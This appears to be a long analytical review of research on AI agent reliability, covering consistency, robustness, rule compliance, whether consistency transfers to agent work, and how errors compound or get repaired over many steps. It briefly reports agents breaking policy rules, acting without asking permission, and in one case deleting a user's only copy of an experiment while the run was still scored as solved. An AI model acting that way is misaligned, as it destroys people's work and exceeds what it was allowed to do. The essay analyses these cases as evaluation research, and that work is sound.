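Between the oldest and newest models, accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and overall reliability by 0.16. Most of that 0.16 came from predictability, which nearly doubled. Robustness had little room to rise, since Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92. So the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy holds best for consistency, which rose by only 0.05. The gain in predictability partly reflects accuracy, because the overall score measures predictability with the Brier metric, which equals the success rate for an agent that is always 100% confident.

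Most models handled tool faults well, as one would expect if they encountered so few. GPT-5.2 was an exception on GAIA, where faults cut its accuracy by 38%. Sensitivity to rewording varied more, with prompt robustness on GAIA ranging from 0.66 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for the best model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does more damage on open-ended tasks because a slightly different reading of a question may lead an agent to start an entirely different web search, while an airline agent has fewer ways to go wrong.

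Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall consistency and scored higher on outcome consistency (0.73 versus 0.69). Princeton's *Key Findings* page attributes this pattern to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Temperature settings may also have contributed. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro have no adjustable temperature, so they ran at the provider's defaults, while the other models ran at a temperature of zero.

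Calibration improved with newer models, but discrimination did not always improve. On GAIA, confidence ratings separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku and only 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model's overall confidence is closer to its actual success rate, but its ratings are less useful for identifying which answers are wrong.

### Consistent and mostly wrong

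Four agents share the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, on the GAIA leaderboard in Princeton's *Benchmark* pages. Three of them answer between 68% and 80% of the questions correctly, while the fourth, Claude 3 Haiku, answers 12.9% correctly. Another agent has a consistency of 0.82 and an accuracy of 25.7%, while GPT-5.5 has a consistency of only 0.60 and an accuracy of 62.8%.

Part of this comes from the formula. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but the outcomes of an agent that nearly always fails cannot vary much. With an average success rate of 12.9%, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.55, whereas an agent that averages 50% could score 0. One way to adjust the scores is to compare each agent's variance with the largest that its accuracy allows. Calculated this way from the published table, Claude 3 Haiku's score drops to 0.64 and Gemini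 3.5 Flash's is 0.76. The agent with 25.7% accuracy also scores 0.76, so high consistency at low accuracy is not purely an artifact of the formula.

Using few runs also raises the score. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, its true outcome consistency is 0, but runs will sometimes agree by chance, so its average score would be 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. The corrected formula describes the runs that took place, as Princeton intended, not how the agent would behave over many more.

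### Whether consistent agents break fewer rules

Nearly all the violations occurred on τ-bench, since every agent scored at least 0.98 for compliance on GAIA. The τ-bench scores below come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 64% |
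| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 6% |

A company that looked only at consistency and prompt robustness would see little reason to avoid Claude 3 Haiku, which broke a rule in almost two thirds of its runs. The gaps in consistency are also small. The scores appear to come from three runs per task rather than the protocol's five, because 20.5% is 16 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. If so, Claude 3 Haiku's three runs ended the same way on 19 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2's on 20 and GPT-5.5's on 21.

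Three models could be unrepresentative, so the next table uses all 15. It shows the Spearman correlation between each score and compliance, calculated for this comparison from Princeton's published tables. Those tables list GAIA scores and two-benchmark averages, so the τ-bench scores can be recovered by subtraction, with small rounding errors.

| Score | Correlation with compliance, both benchmarks averaged | Correlation with compliance, τ-bench alone |
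|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Prompt robustness | −0.04 | −0.16 |

The τ-bench column is a better guide than the average, which mixes consistency on GAIA with violations that happened elsewhere. More consistent agents tended to break fewer rules, and the correlation rises to about 0.73 without Claude 3 Haiku. But accuracy predicted compliance better. Adjusting for accuracy reduces the correlation between consistency and compliance to about 0.36, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 15 agents. These data therefore give little reason to think that someone choosing between agents could predict rule-breaking better by measuring consistency as well as accuracy.

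Prompt robustness had no useful relationship with compliance. This is weak evidence about paraphrase consistency, because gains and losses from rewording can cancel out in the robustness metric. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score means only that rewording did not reduce its 20.5% success rate.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide the worst failures, which are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average score. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in it.

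Averaging safety with the other parts of reliability would conceal how often and how severely Claude 3 Haiku broke rules on τ-bench. The agent broke a rule in 50 of 78 runs, and those runs have an average severity weight of 0.7. Its safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, is therefore 0.55. Its overall reliability is 0.70, and including safety as a fourth equal part would lower that only to 0.66. Given the average severity, at least 20 of the 50 runs must include a violation that the judge placed in the top category. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, which fits the newer models better than this one.

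However, a separate safety score is still an average over runs. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 on τ-bench, and by the same arithmetic at least one of its five violations was in the top category. A company would need to read those five records to learn whether the agent refunded too much or exposed another customer's data. The sample is also too small to rule out rare disasters. An agent with no violations in 78 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of nearly 4%.

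### Steady totals that hide changing answers

Averages can also hide changes in which tasks an agent gets right. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. To answer a question, the agent had to write an input file for PHREEQC, a scientific simulator, then run the simulation and read the output. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so any variation comes from the agent.

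Zhang and colleagues ran the benchmark three more times for each of five models. Total accuracy was fairly steady, with standard deviations between 0.6 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 4.1 points (GPT-5.1). This is weak evidence that the models answered individual questions consistently, because changes on individual questions tend to cancel out in the total. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 54% correctly. If it had a 54% chance of answering each question correctly in every run, about half of its results would change from one run to the next, but the standard deviation of the total would be only 3.5 points.

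The study compared answers item by item, with and without the simulator. Using the simulator raised the accuracy of all five models by 15 to 47 points over answering directly, but each model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Correct without simulator | Of those, lost with simulator | Accuracy with simulator on questions previously right | Accuracy with simulator on questions previously wrong |
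|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 14 | 83% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 10 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 19 | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 24 | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 32 | 59% | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the losses as errors that tool use introduced, and conclude that tools never simply add correct answers. Guessing explains many of the losses at least as well. Without the simulator, the models got 27% to 42% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. If a model guessed correctly and then made a mistake with the simulator, it lost only a lucky answer. The last two columns support this explanation, because agents succeeded with the simulator about as often whether or not they had answered the question correctly without it. GPT-5.4 was even slightly less likely to succeed on questions it had answered correctly before. An evaluator therefore couldn't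 have used the direct answers to predict which tasks an agent would fail with the simulator.

This benchmark also complicates Princeton's finding that changes in format do little harm. Zhang and colleagues compared giving agents the simulator's output directly (cut to 100,000 characters) with giving them a list of section headings and line numbers to look up. The three strongest models did as well or slightly better with the headings, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 lost 9.5 and 7.5 points, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 47.0% to 23.5%, largely because it ran out of steps before giving an answer. An agent that handles renamed fields may still fail when a tool returns its results in a different format.

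### Objections and limits

Rabanser and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that reliability needs no separate measurement because better models will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. They accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it. Imperfect agents with the same success rate can still differ in how predictable their failures are.

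In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection would take agents to full reliability in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

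Their reply is convincing for consistency, which has barely improved as accuracy has risen. It is less convincing for compliance, which closely tracked accuracy across the 15 agents. Still, GPT-5.2 broke rules slightly less often than GPT-5.5, even though its success rate was 19 points lower, so a company can't assume that the more capable of two agents is the safer one.

The other objection is that more consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is useless, and an agent that tries different routes may handle obstacles better than one that follows a fixed plan. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that companies change the weights or drop metrics that don't suit their purpose. The tracker's ranking does not make that adjustment, so an agent can rank lower for taking different routes to the correct refund.

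Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and a model's scores can differ between them. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, consistency is 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. A company that knew only the GAIA figure would expect an airline agent to be much less consistent than the τ-bench figure suggests.

The study also used a single agent design for each benchmark, so faults in the design can look like properties of the model. While checking the GAIA software, Princeton found that agents failed every task with an Excel file because a component was missing. Such a failure is consistent whichever model is running. Agents could also find the correct answers in a file they had access to and in online copies of the benchmark. Princeton fixed these problems before publishing the current scores.

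Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero where possible, which they warn may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best. This affects consistency most.

Finally, the safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which the study does not validate against human ratings. GPT-4o is older than most of the agents it assessed. If it overlooks a subtle error in a refund calculation, the agent gets credit for compliance. Rabanser and colleagues list human validation as future work. Until that is done, a company that wants to make deployment conditional on these metrics would need people to check a sample of GPT-4o's decisions, including some where it found no violation.

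## Whether consistency on simple questions carries over to agent work

If consistency on simple questions carries over to agent work, a company could choose between models by asking each one a few hundred simple questions, and skip much of the more expensive testing of agents. But no published study appears to report the correlation, across a group of models, between how consistently they answer simple questions and how often they fail as agents, so the available evidence is indirect.

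### Judging an action and carrying it out

The closest experiment, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), tests how models judge whether they need permission to act. It has 156 short scenarios in which an assistant is about to do something for a user. In one, the user asks it to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash is reasonable, but permanently deleting it is riskier because the user can't get it back. Ten models read each scenario and a proposed action five times, and each time chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks in which the models had 15 simulated tools and had to work out the action themselves.

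All ten models chose to ask the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. The experiment can't show why, because the tasks also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission.

Each model's judgments predicted its own actions fairly well. A model was more likely to use the proposed tool in scenarios where it had more often judged that it should act, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.75. But the judgments did not predict which models would act most. Models that more often judged that they should act were, if anything, less likely to use the tool (a correlation of −0.49), and that correlation nearly disappeared without the two Gemini models. A company could therefore use such questions to predict which tasks a given model will go ahead with, but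 not to choose the most cautious of the ten models, and the transfer claim is about choosing between models.

In the experiment, the share of scenarios on which a model gave the same judgment all five times ranged from 53% to 94%. Models with a higher share also tended to change their judgments less when Pochampally asked the question in a different but equivalent format, at least when they were only answering questions. The correlation between this share and the largest change was −0.73.

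The stability of a model's answers had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often its tool calls exactly matched the expected ones. This is only weak evidence that consistency doesn't carry over to agent work, because exact matching is a poor measure of failure. It accepted 59% of the calls to the proposed tool, while two people who reviewed a sample of calls estimated that 94% to 96% did what was intended. Most of the mismatches were differences in formatting. With only ten models, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of 0.6 in either direction.

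### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind published a much larger test of simple questions, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same reasoning. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve reordering text or following a formatting rule. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its seed prompt without tools, which typically took about a minute.

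Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times, also without tools. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four attempts | All four attempts | All sixteen attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
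| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 44.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, in the last column, though they got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On average, about half of a model's shortfall on this measure came from prompts it failed all six times. Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail for lack of ability, because nearly every model could solve at least one prompt in each family. But a model can solve one prompt in a family and never solve another, so this conclusion is too generous.

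The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, repeated almost all of its errors. It failed 2.2% of single attempts, and 2.1% of prompts remained unsolved after four attempts. A company that checked this model by repeating prompts would see almost no disagreement, even on the prompts the model gets wrong.

Failures also rarely spread from one prompt to its close variants. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four prompts of a family were unrelated, it would get all sixteen attempts right in 77.4% of families. It did so in 80.5%. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but all the models together failed only 11 attempts on the other three prompts. If a wrong answer barely predicts failure on a near copy of the question, it is unlikely to predict failure on a particular refund. But a model's average over hundreds of prompts could still be related to its average on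 agent tasks.

The scores don't measure how often models fail everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models on a test panel had failed it in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to the variants, with a panel of seven. The exam is therefore a collection of prompts that some models failed in mid-2026. It can still be used to compare newer models, and 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the prompts were finished.

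The subject matter is also far from most office work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and most of these were miscounted objects or misjudged positions and directions. An agent that handles refunds works mostly with text, so many of the differences between models on the exam come from a skill it hardly uses. The top nine models got all sixteen attempts right in 83% to 97% of text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of families with images. The image results may be more relevant to agents that operate a computer from screenshots.

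Even on the same prompts, the ranking depends on how much the models reason before answering. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the strictest measure and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At the low setting, the older model led, 80.9% to 74.3%. A company that runs its agent on a low setting to save money could choose the wrong model if it relied on the ranking from the highest setting.

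Kelly and colleagues left out agent tasks so that their results would reflect the model and not its tools or the software around it. In Section 5.3, they write that the uneven reliability they found extends to agent work. They cite other studies in which leading models often fail to finish multi-step tasks, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. They also cite Rabanser and colleagues' finding that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy.

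Kelly and colleagues propose that a basic slip in perception or procedure can make a longer task fail. This is plausible, since an agent that misreads one number in an order may refund the wrong amount. But models can be unreliable both on simple prompts and as agents without the same models being the worst at both. The exam's developers don't compare models' results on the two, and they list agent tasks as future work.

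### The same order on two kinds of agent task

Mehta also tested the four models from the HotpotQA study on coding tasks and found that they ranked in the same order of consistency. The coding test used 50 bugs from five software projects, with five runs per bug. Mehta measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, dividing the standard deviation by the mean so that longer runs would not automatically look less consistent.

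| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in steps, coding | 17.7% | 30.3% | 46.8% | 68.9% |
| Average steps, coding | 53.3 | 10.5 | 81.8 | 27.9 |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 81.5% | 79.6% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Success on the first ten coding tasks | 58% | 32% | not reported | 4% |

Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. Task length doesn't explain the order either, since Claude's runs were five times as long as GPT-5's and varied less. Still, four models and one measure are too little evidence for Mehta's conclusion that consistency is a stable property of a model that doesn't depend on the benchmark. In Mehta's *Confident and Wrong*, Claude varied least in its number of steps but most in its code changes, so a different measure could have given a different order.

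The result also only partly addresses whether consistency on simple questions carries over to agent work. Both settings involve agents, and Mehta compared consistency in one with consistency in the other, not with failure. Success rates on the coding tasks cover only ten of the 50 bugs and three of the four models.

The four models rank slightly differently on consistency than on accuracy. Gemini was more consistent than Llama on HotpotQA but 1.5 points less accurate. This is weak evidence that consistency is more than a by-product of accuracy, because a gap of 1.5 points could easily be noise. When Mehta simulated evaluations that used one run per question, 29.3% of them ranked the four models differently from the full data. Gemini 3 Pro is also much newer than Llama 3.1 70B and stronger on most tests, so a broader measure of ability might rank the four models in the same order as consistency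 does.

### General capability as a common cause

Even if a larger comparison found that consistent models were also better agents, general capability could explain both. If it did, a company that already knew which model was more capable would learn nothing extra from a consistency test.

In Humanity's First Exam, the strictest consistency score ranks the 18 models in almost the same order as accuracy on a single attempt does. The Spearman correlation between the two, calculated here from the published results, is 0.995, and the rankings differ only in a few neighboring places. If the strictest score turned out to predict agent success, single-attempt accuracy on the same prompts would predict it almost equally well.

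Researchers can remove the effect of capability with a partial correlation. They predict each model's consistency on questions from its capability, predict its agent success from its capability in the same way, and then correlate what the predictions leave unexplained. Let r_QA be the correlation between question consistency and agent success, and let r_QC and r_AC be their correlations with capability. The partial correlation is

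(r_QA − r_QC × r_AC) / √((1 − r_QC²)(1 − r_AC²)).

Capability may explain much or little of the correlation between question consistency and agent success, depending on how strongly it correlates with each. Suppose consistency and success have a correlation of 0.70. If each has a correlation of 0.80 with capability, the partial correlation, which adjusts for capability, is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so capability accounts for most of the relationship. If each has a correlation of only 0.50 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.60, so most of the relationship remains. Among the 15 agents in Princeton's tables, a similar adjustment for accuracy reduced the correlation between consistency and rule-following from 0.65 to about 0.36.

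Adjusting for capability requires a good measure of it. A single benchmark score is an imperfect measure, so some of the effect of capability stays in the result and makes consistency look more useful than it is. The adjustment can also remove too much, since consistency may be part of the reason a model is accurate. This second problem matters less to a company that already has accuracy figures and only wants to know whether a consistency test would add useful information.

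Testing only a few models also limits what a study can detect. The test statistic for a correlation r across n models is r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²). With 15 models, it must exceed 2.16 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so r must be above about 0.51, or 0.53 after adjusting for capability. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 15 models would fail to find a significant result about two times in three. Models from the same company also tend to share training data and methods, so 15 models provide less evidence than 15 independent ones would.

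### Models that took both kinds of test

Of the 29 models that Kelly and colleagues scored, only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also among the 15 that Rabanser and colleagues tested as agents. They make a useful comparison because their accuracy on single attempts at the exam was nearly equal, at 84.5% and 83.6%. On the exam, GPT-5.5 was more consistent, getting all sixteen attempts right in 51.7% of families, compared with 43.6% for Gemini. In the agent tests, Gemini was more consistent, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5, and it also completed more of the tasks.

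This is very weak evidence against transfer, since two unrelated rankings of two models disagree half the time. Each exam score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the models may not differ in consistency on the exam. Kelly and colleagues also included both models in the panel they used to select prompts, which probably lowered both scores, perhaps by different amounts. The comparison also depends on the agent measure, as GPT-5.5 scored higher than Gemini on handling reworded instructions (0.95 versus 0.85), which agrees with the exam.

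Seven of the models in *DelegationBench* were also given the exam, so their scores can be compared with their judgments about permission, though not with their success as agents. Models with higher exam scores tended to choose action more often in cases where Pochampally's three human annotators would have held back. The Spearman correlation, calculated here from the published scores, is 0.54, below the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven models. The models also ran on different reasoning settings in the two tests. Still, a model can answer simple questions reliably and be too quick to take actions such as deleting files.

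### A test that could settle the matter

A decisive study would use the same subject matter for the questions and the agent tasks. For example, each model could read a shop's refund policy and answer a few hundred short questions about it, such as how much to refund when a customer paid partly with a voucher. Researchers would ask each question several times and in several wordings. They would then turn the same cases into tasks in a simulated shop, where the agent has to find the order, apply the rule and pay the refund, and they would keep the model's settings the same throughout. If consistency on the questions failed to predict agent failures, a difference in subject matter could not explain the result.

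The question score would need to separate consistency from accuracy as far as possible. Faghih and colleagues use a measure that helps. It takes questions a model answers correctly in the original wording and counts how often rewording changes the answer. Researchers should also compare decisions rather than text, because in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, fewer than 5% of final responses matched word for word, even when the runs called the same tools in the same order.

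Researchers could control for accuracy by calculating a partial correlation or by comparing models with nearly equal accuracy, like GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For stronger evidence, they could run an experiment in which they train several versions of one model to differ in consistency but not accuracy, then compare their failure rates as agents. The result is hard to predict, since Paleka and colleagues found that making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate.

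A study that relied on partial correlation would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 86 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. Thirty is roughly the number tested on Humanity's First Exam. Noisy scores would increase the number of models needed. If random error made up 30% of the variation in both scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35 on average.

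The agent tasks should include unclear instructions. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules about when to ask permission, the models followed the rules with 97% to 100% accuracy, which left almost no differences to predict. Gaps between the models' judgments and their actions appeared when the instructions were open to interpretation, as in the request to clean up the Downloads folder.

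Finally, the study would have to grade failures by severity, so that refunding the wrong customer counts for more than a badly worded email. Rabanser and colleagues already weight rule violations this way, but people would need to check the grades. In Pochampally's study, human reviewers found six calls that did something narrower than the proposed action and judged all six safer. An automatic check for exact matches would have counted them as failures.

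Severe failures may also be too rare to rank models by. If an agent pays the wrong customer once in 500 runs, a thousand runs will contain about two such payments, and a model with half that failure rate could easily have as many. Researchers would need far more runs per model, or tasks where serious mistakes are likely.

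## How small inconsistencies grow or fade over many steps

A 1% error rate is acceptable for many chatbot uses, but it can make an agent unreliable, because an agent may need a hundred steps to finish a task and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, only 37% of 100-step runs contain no error (0.99¹⁰⁰). That share rises to 90% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and falls to 13% at 98%.

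A slight inconsistency could therefore have a large effect on an agent's results if the unusual actions are usually mistakes. Often they are harmless, such as wording an email differently without changing the outcome. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly across runs and that the agent never repairs one, and these assumptions rarely hold for real agents.

### Clustering and repair

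At a given average error rate, errors affect fewer runs when they cluster. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at every step. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, and 57% of 100-step runs contain no error, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% risk. Errors also cluster when one early error causes ten later ones, which raise the error count without affecting any more runs. A company that estimates an error rate by pooling steps from many runs, and then assumes errors are independent, will tend to predict too few error-free runs.

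Repair can make a larger difference, depending on how many chances the agent gets. Let e be the chance that an agent on the right track makes an error at a given step, and q the chance that an agent off track gets back at a given step. The chance of being on track after t steps is

q/(e + q) + (e/(e + q)) × (1 − e − q)^t.

The table uses e = 1% throughout.

| Assumption about repair | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
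|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% |
| The agent repairs 30% of errors at once and never repairs the rest | 50% | 0.09% |
| Every later step brings a 10% chance of repair | 91% | 91% |
| As above, but one error in ten is irreversible | 84% | 37% |

When an agent can keep trying to repair an error, its chance of success levels off instead of falling toward zero. If even a small minority of errors are irreversible, the chance of success declines toward zero again. For example, an agent can revise a draft many times, but it may be unable to recover money it has paid to the wrong customer.

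### How often agents recover

Measured repair rates are mostly low. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. Of the runs with a mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Applying the 30.5% recovery rate to the original example raises the success rate from 37% to about 56% (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.305). This is probably too high for 100 steps, because the software and computer-use runs averaged only about 30 steps, and agents have more chances to make further mistakes in a longer run.

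Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the feedback they received. Software agents rarely noticed their own mistakes but often recovered, because feedback from the environment showed what they had missed. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck because they received less feedback.

Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This suggests that errors spread, but some of the effect may arise because difficult runs contain more errors throughout.

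Qwen3-8B, a small model, did worse. On two tool-use benchmarks, it later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in just 14% of the runs that had any (*ReflectPO*, 2026). Partial repair may not help much. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Some errors are harmless, since agents completed some runs without repairing any.

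Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined why repair fails, using 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. Claude, not a person, annotated these runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

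A successful outcome can also hide an irreversible error. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that the benchmark scored as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find.

### Drift from the usual solution path

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) investigated why an agent sometimes fails at a task it can do. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use applications such as Gmail and Notion. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain differences between the runs. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs, 515 included both a success and a failure.

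Lee defined the usual solution path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs on a task used. This count excludes runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the two sets combined. If the usual tools are "fetch", "write" and "finish", and a run uses "fetch", "search" and "finish", its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5.

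On average, successful runs scored 0.06 higher than failed ones, a difference that Lee associates with a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. One off-path call raised the chance that the next would be off-path by 22.7 points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The increase was larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7 points).

Failing runs were hard to tell from successful ones until late. The adherence gap was not statistically significant at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through, was barely significant at 75%, and was clear only at the end. This is consistent with the early faults that Wang and colleagues found, because an agent can misread a fact or adopt a bad plan and still call the usual tools.

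Lee reasons that runs of the same model on the same task differ only in random sampling, and concludes from this that drifting from the path causes failure. Comparing such runs rules out task difficulty, the most obvious alternative explanation, which is an advantage over most studies of agent consistency. But nobody assigned runs to stay on or leave the path. An agent that hits an obstacle may try unusual tools because it is already failing, and Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both whether it stays on the path and whether it succeeds.

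Two details make the causal reading less convincing. In Lee's example, the usual tools include the one that writes the required file, and the failed run never wrote it. That omission both lowers adherence and is the failure. Agents also retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, so some off-path calls follow one another because the agent is repeating itself. The study gives good evidence that drift accompanies failure, but only an experiment that pushes some runs back onto the path could show how much failure drift causes.

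Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs at the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not test this, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do. An ordinary restart is only another attempt, and attempts in the mixed group succeeded about 49% of the time, so roughly half of the predicted gain seems more realistic. Restarting is also safe only if the agent has not yet taken an action that is hard to undo, such as sending an email or paying a refund.

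Drift can explain only a minority of the failures in this dataset. The published counts imply that about 85% of failed runs came from cases where a model failed the same task all three times. Some of those models may have been capable of the task, since each had only three attempts, but most failures occurred without any disagreement between outcomes.

### Correct history and the agent's own history

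An early error can spoil later steps by giving the agent wrong information, by making its later decisions worse, or both. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. They gave models chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool transformed a number, and the model had to choose the next tool based on whether the result was odd or even. The model made each call after a correct history supplied by the researchers in one condition, and after its own earlier calls, including any mistakes, in the other.

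The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the most data.

| Calls in the chain | Correct calls, correct history | Correct calls, own history | Share of correct calls lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 15% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 69% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68% |

When its history was correct, the model did only somewhat worse on longer chains, so most of the decline came from its own earlier mistakes. Another small model lost 68% at six calls. Stronger models lost much less. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 calls from its own history, so these tasks were too easy to show how its errors would spread.

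The researchers planned to estimate how often models recover from errors, but their scoring method couldn't detect recovery. A call counted as correct only if it matched the original answer key. After one wrong choice, the model had a different number from the one in the key, and the later correct values depended on constants inside the tools that it never saw. It could match the key again only by luck, and in all 580 cases where another call followed a wrong one, that call was also wrong. The data therefore can't distinguish a model that corrects itself 20% of the time from one that never does.

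The statistical software still returned estimates of the damage from an earlier error that looked precise, 0.92 for one model and 0.73 for the other, although the scoring rule fixed the true value at exactly 1. Noorain and colleagues warn that the same problem affects any benchmark that compares calls with a fixed sequence the model cannot reconstruct.

They then rescored the saved responses, counting a call as correct if it was right for the number the model had at that point, even if that number was wrong. By this measure, an earlier error reduced later accuracy by 15% for Llama and 32% for the other small model, with wide margins of error. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from calls that were correct for a wrong number. Similarly, an agent that looks up the wrong order can apply the refund policy correctly and still refund the wrong amount.

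### Visible faults and silent ones

When a tool returns an error message, the agent can at least detect that something went wrong. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with such faults on 161 tasks involving simulated services such as email, calendars and customer records. Each call had a 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% chance of a fault, which was a "too many requests" error, a server error or a delay of two to four seconds. At the highest setting, about 42% of calls returned an error, compared with the roughly 2% that agents would have seen in Princeton's fault test.

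The chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) barely changed, while the chance of success in all three (pass^3) fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best of the three models in the main experiment. Its pass^3 fell from 70.8% without faults to 56.5% at the highest fault setting, while its pass@3 fell from about 81% to 77%. Additional models lost an average of 9.3 points on pass^3 and 3.1 on pass@3.

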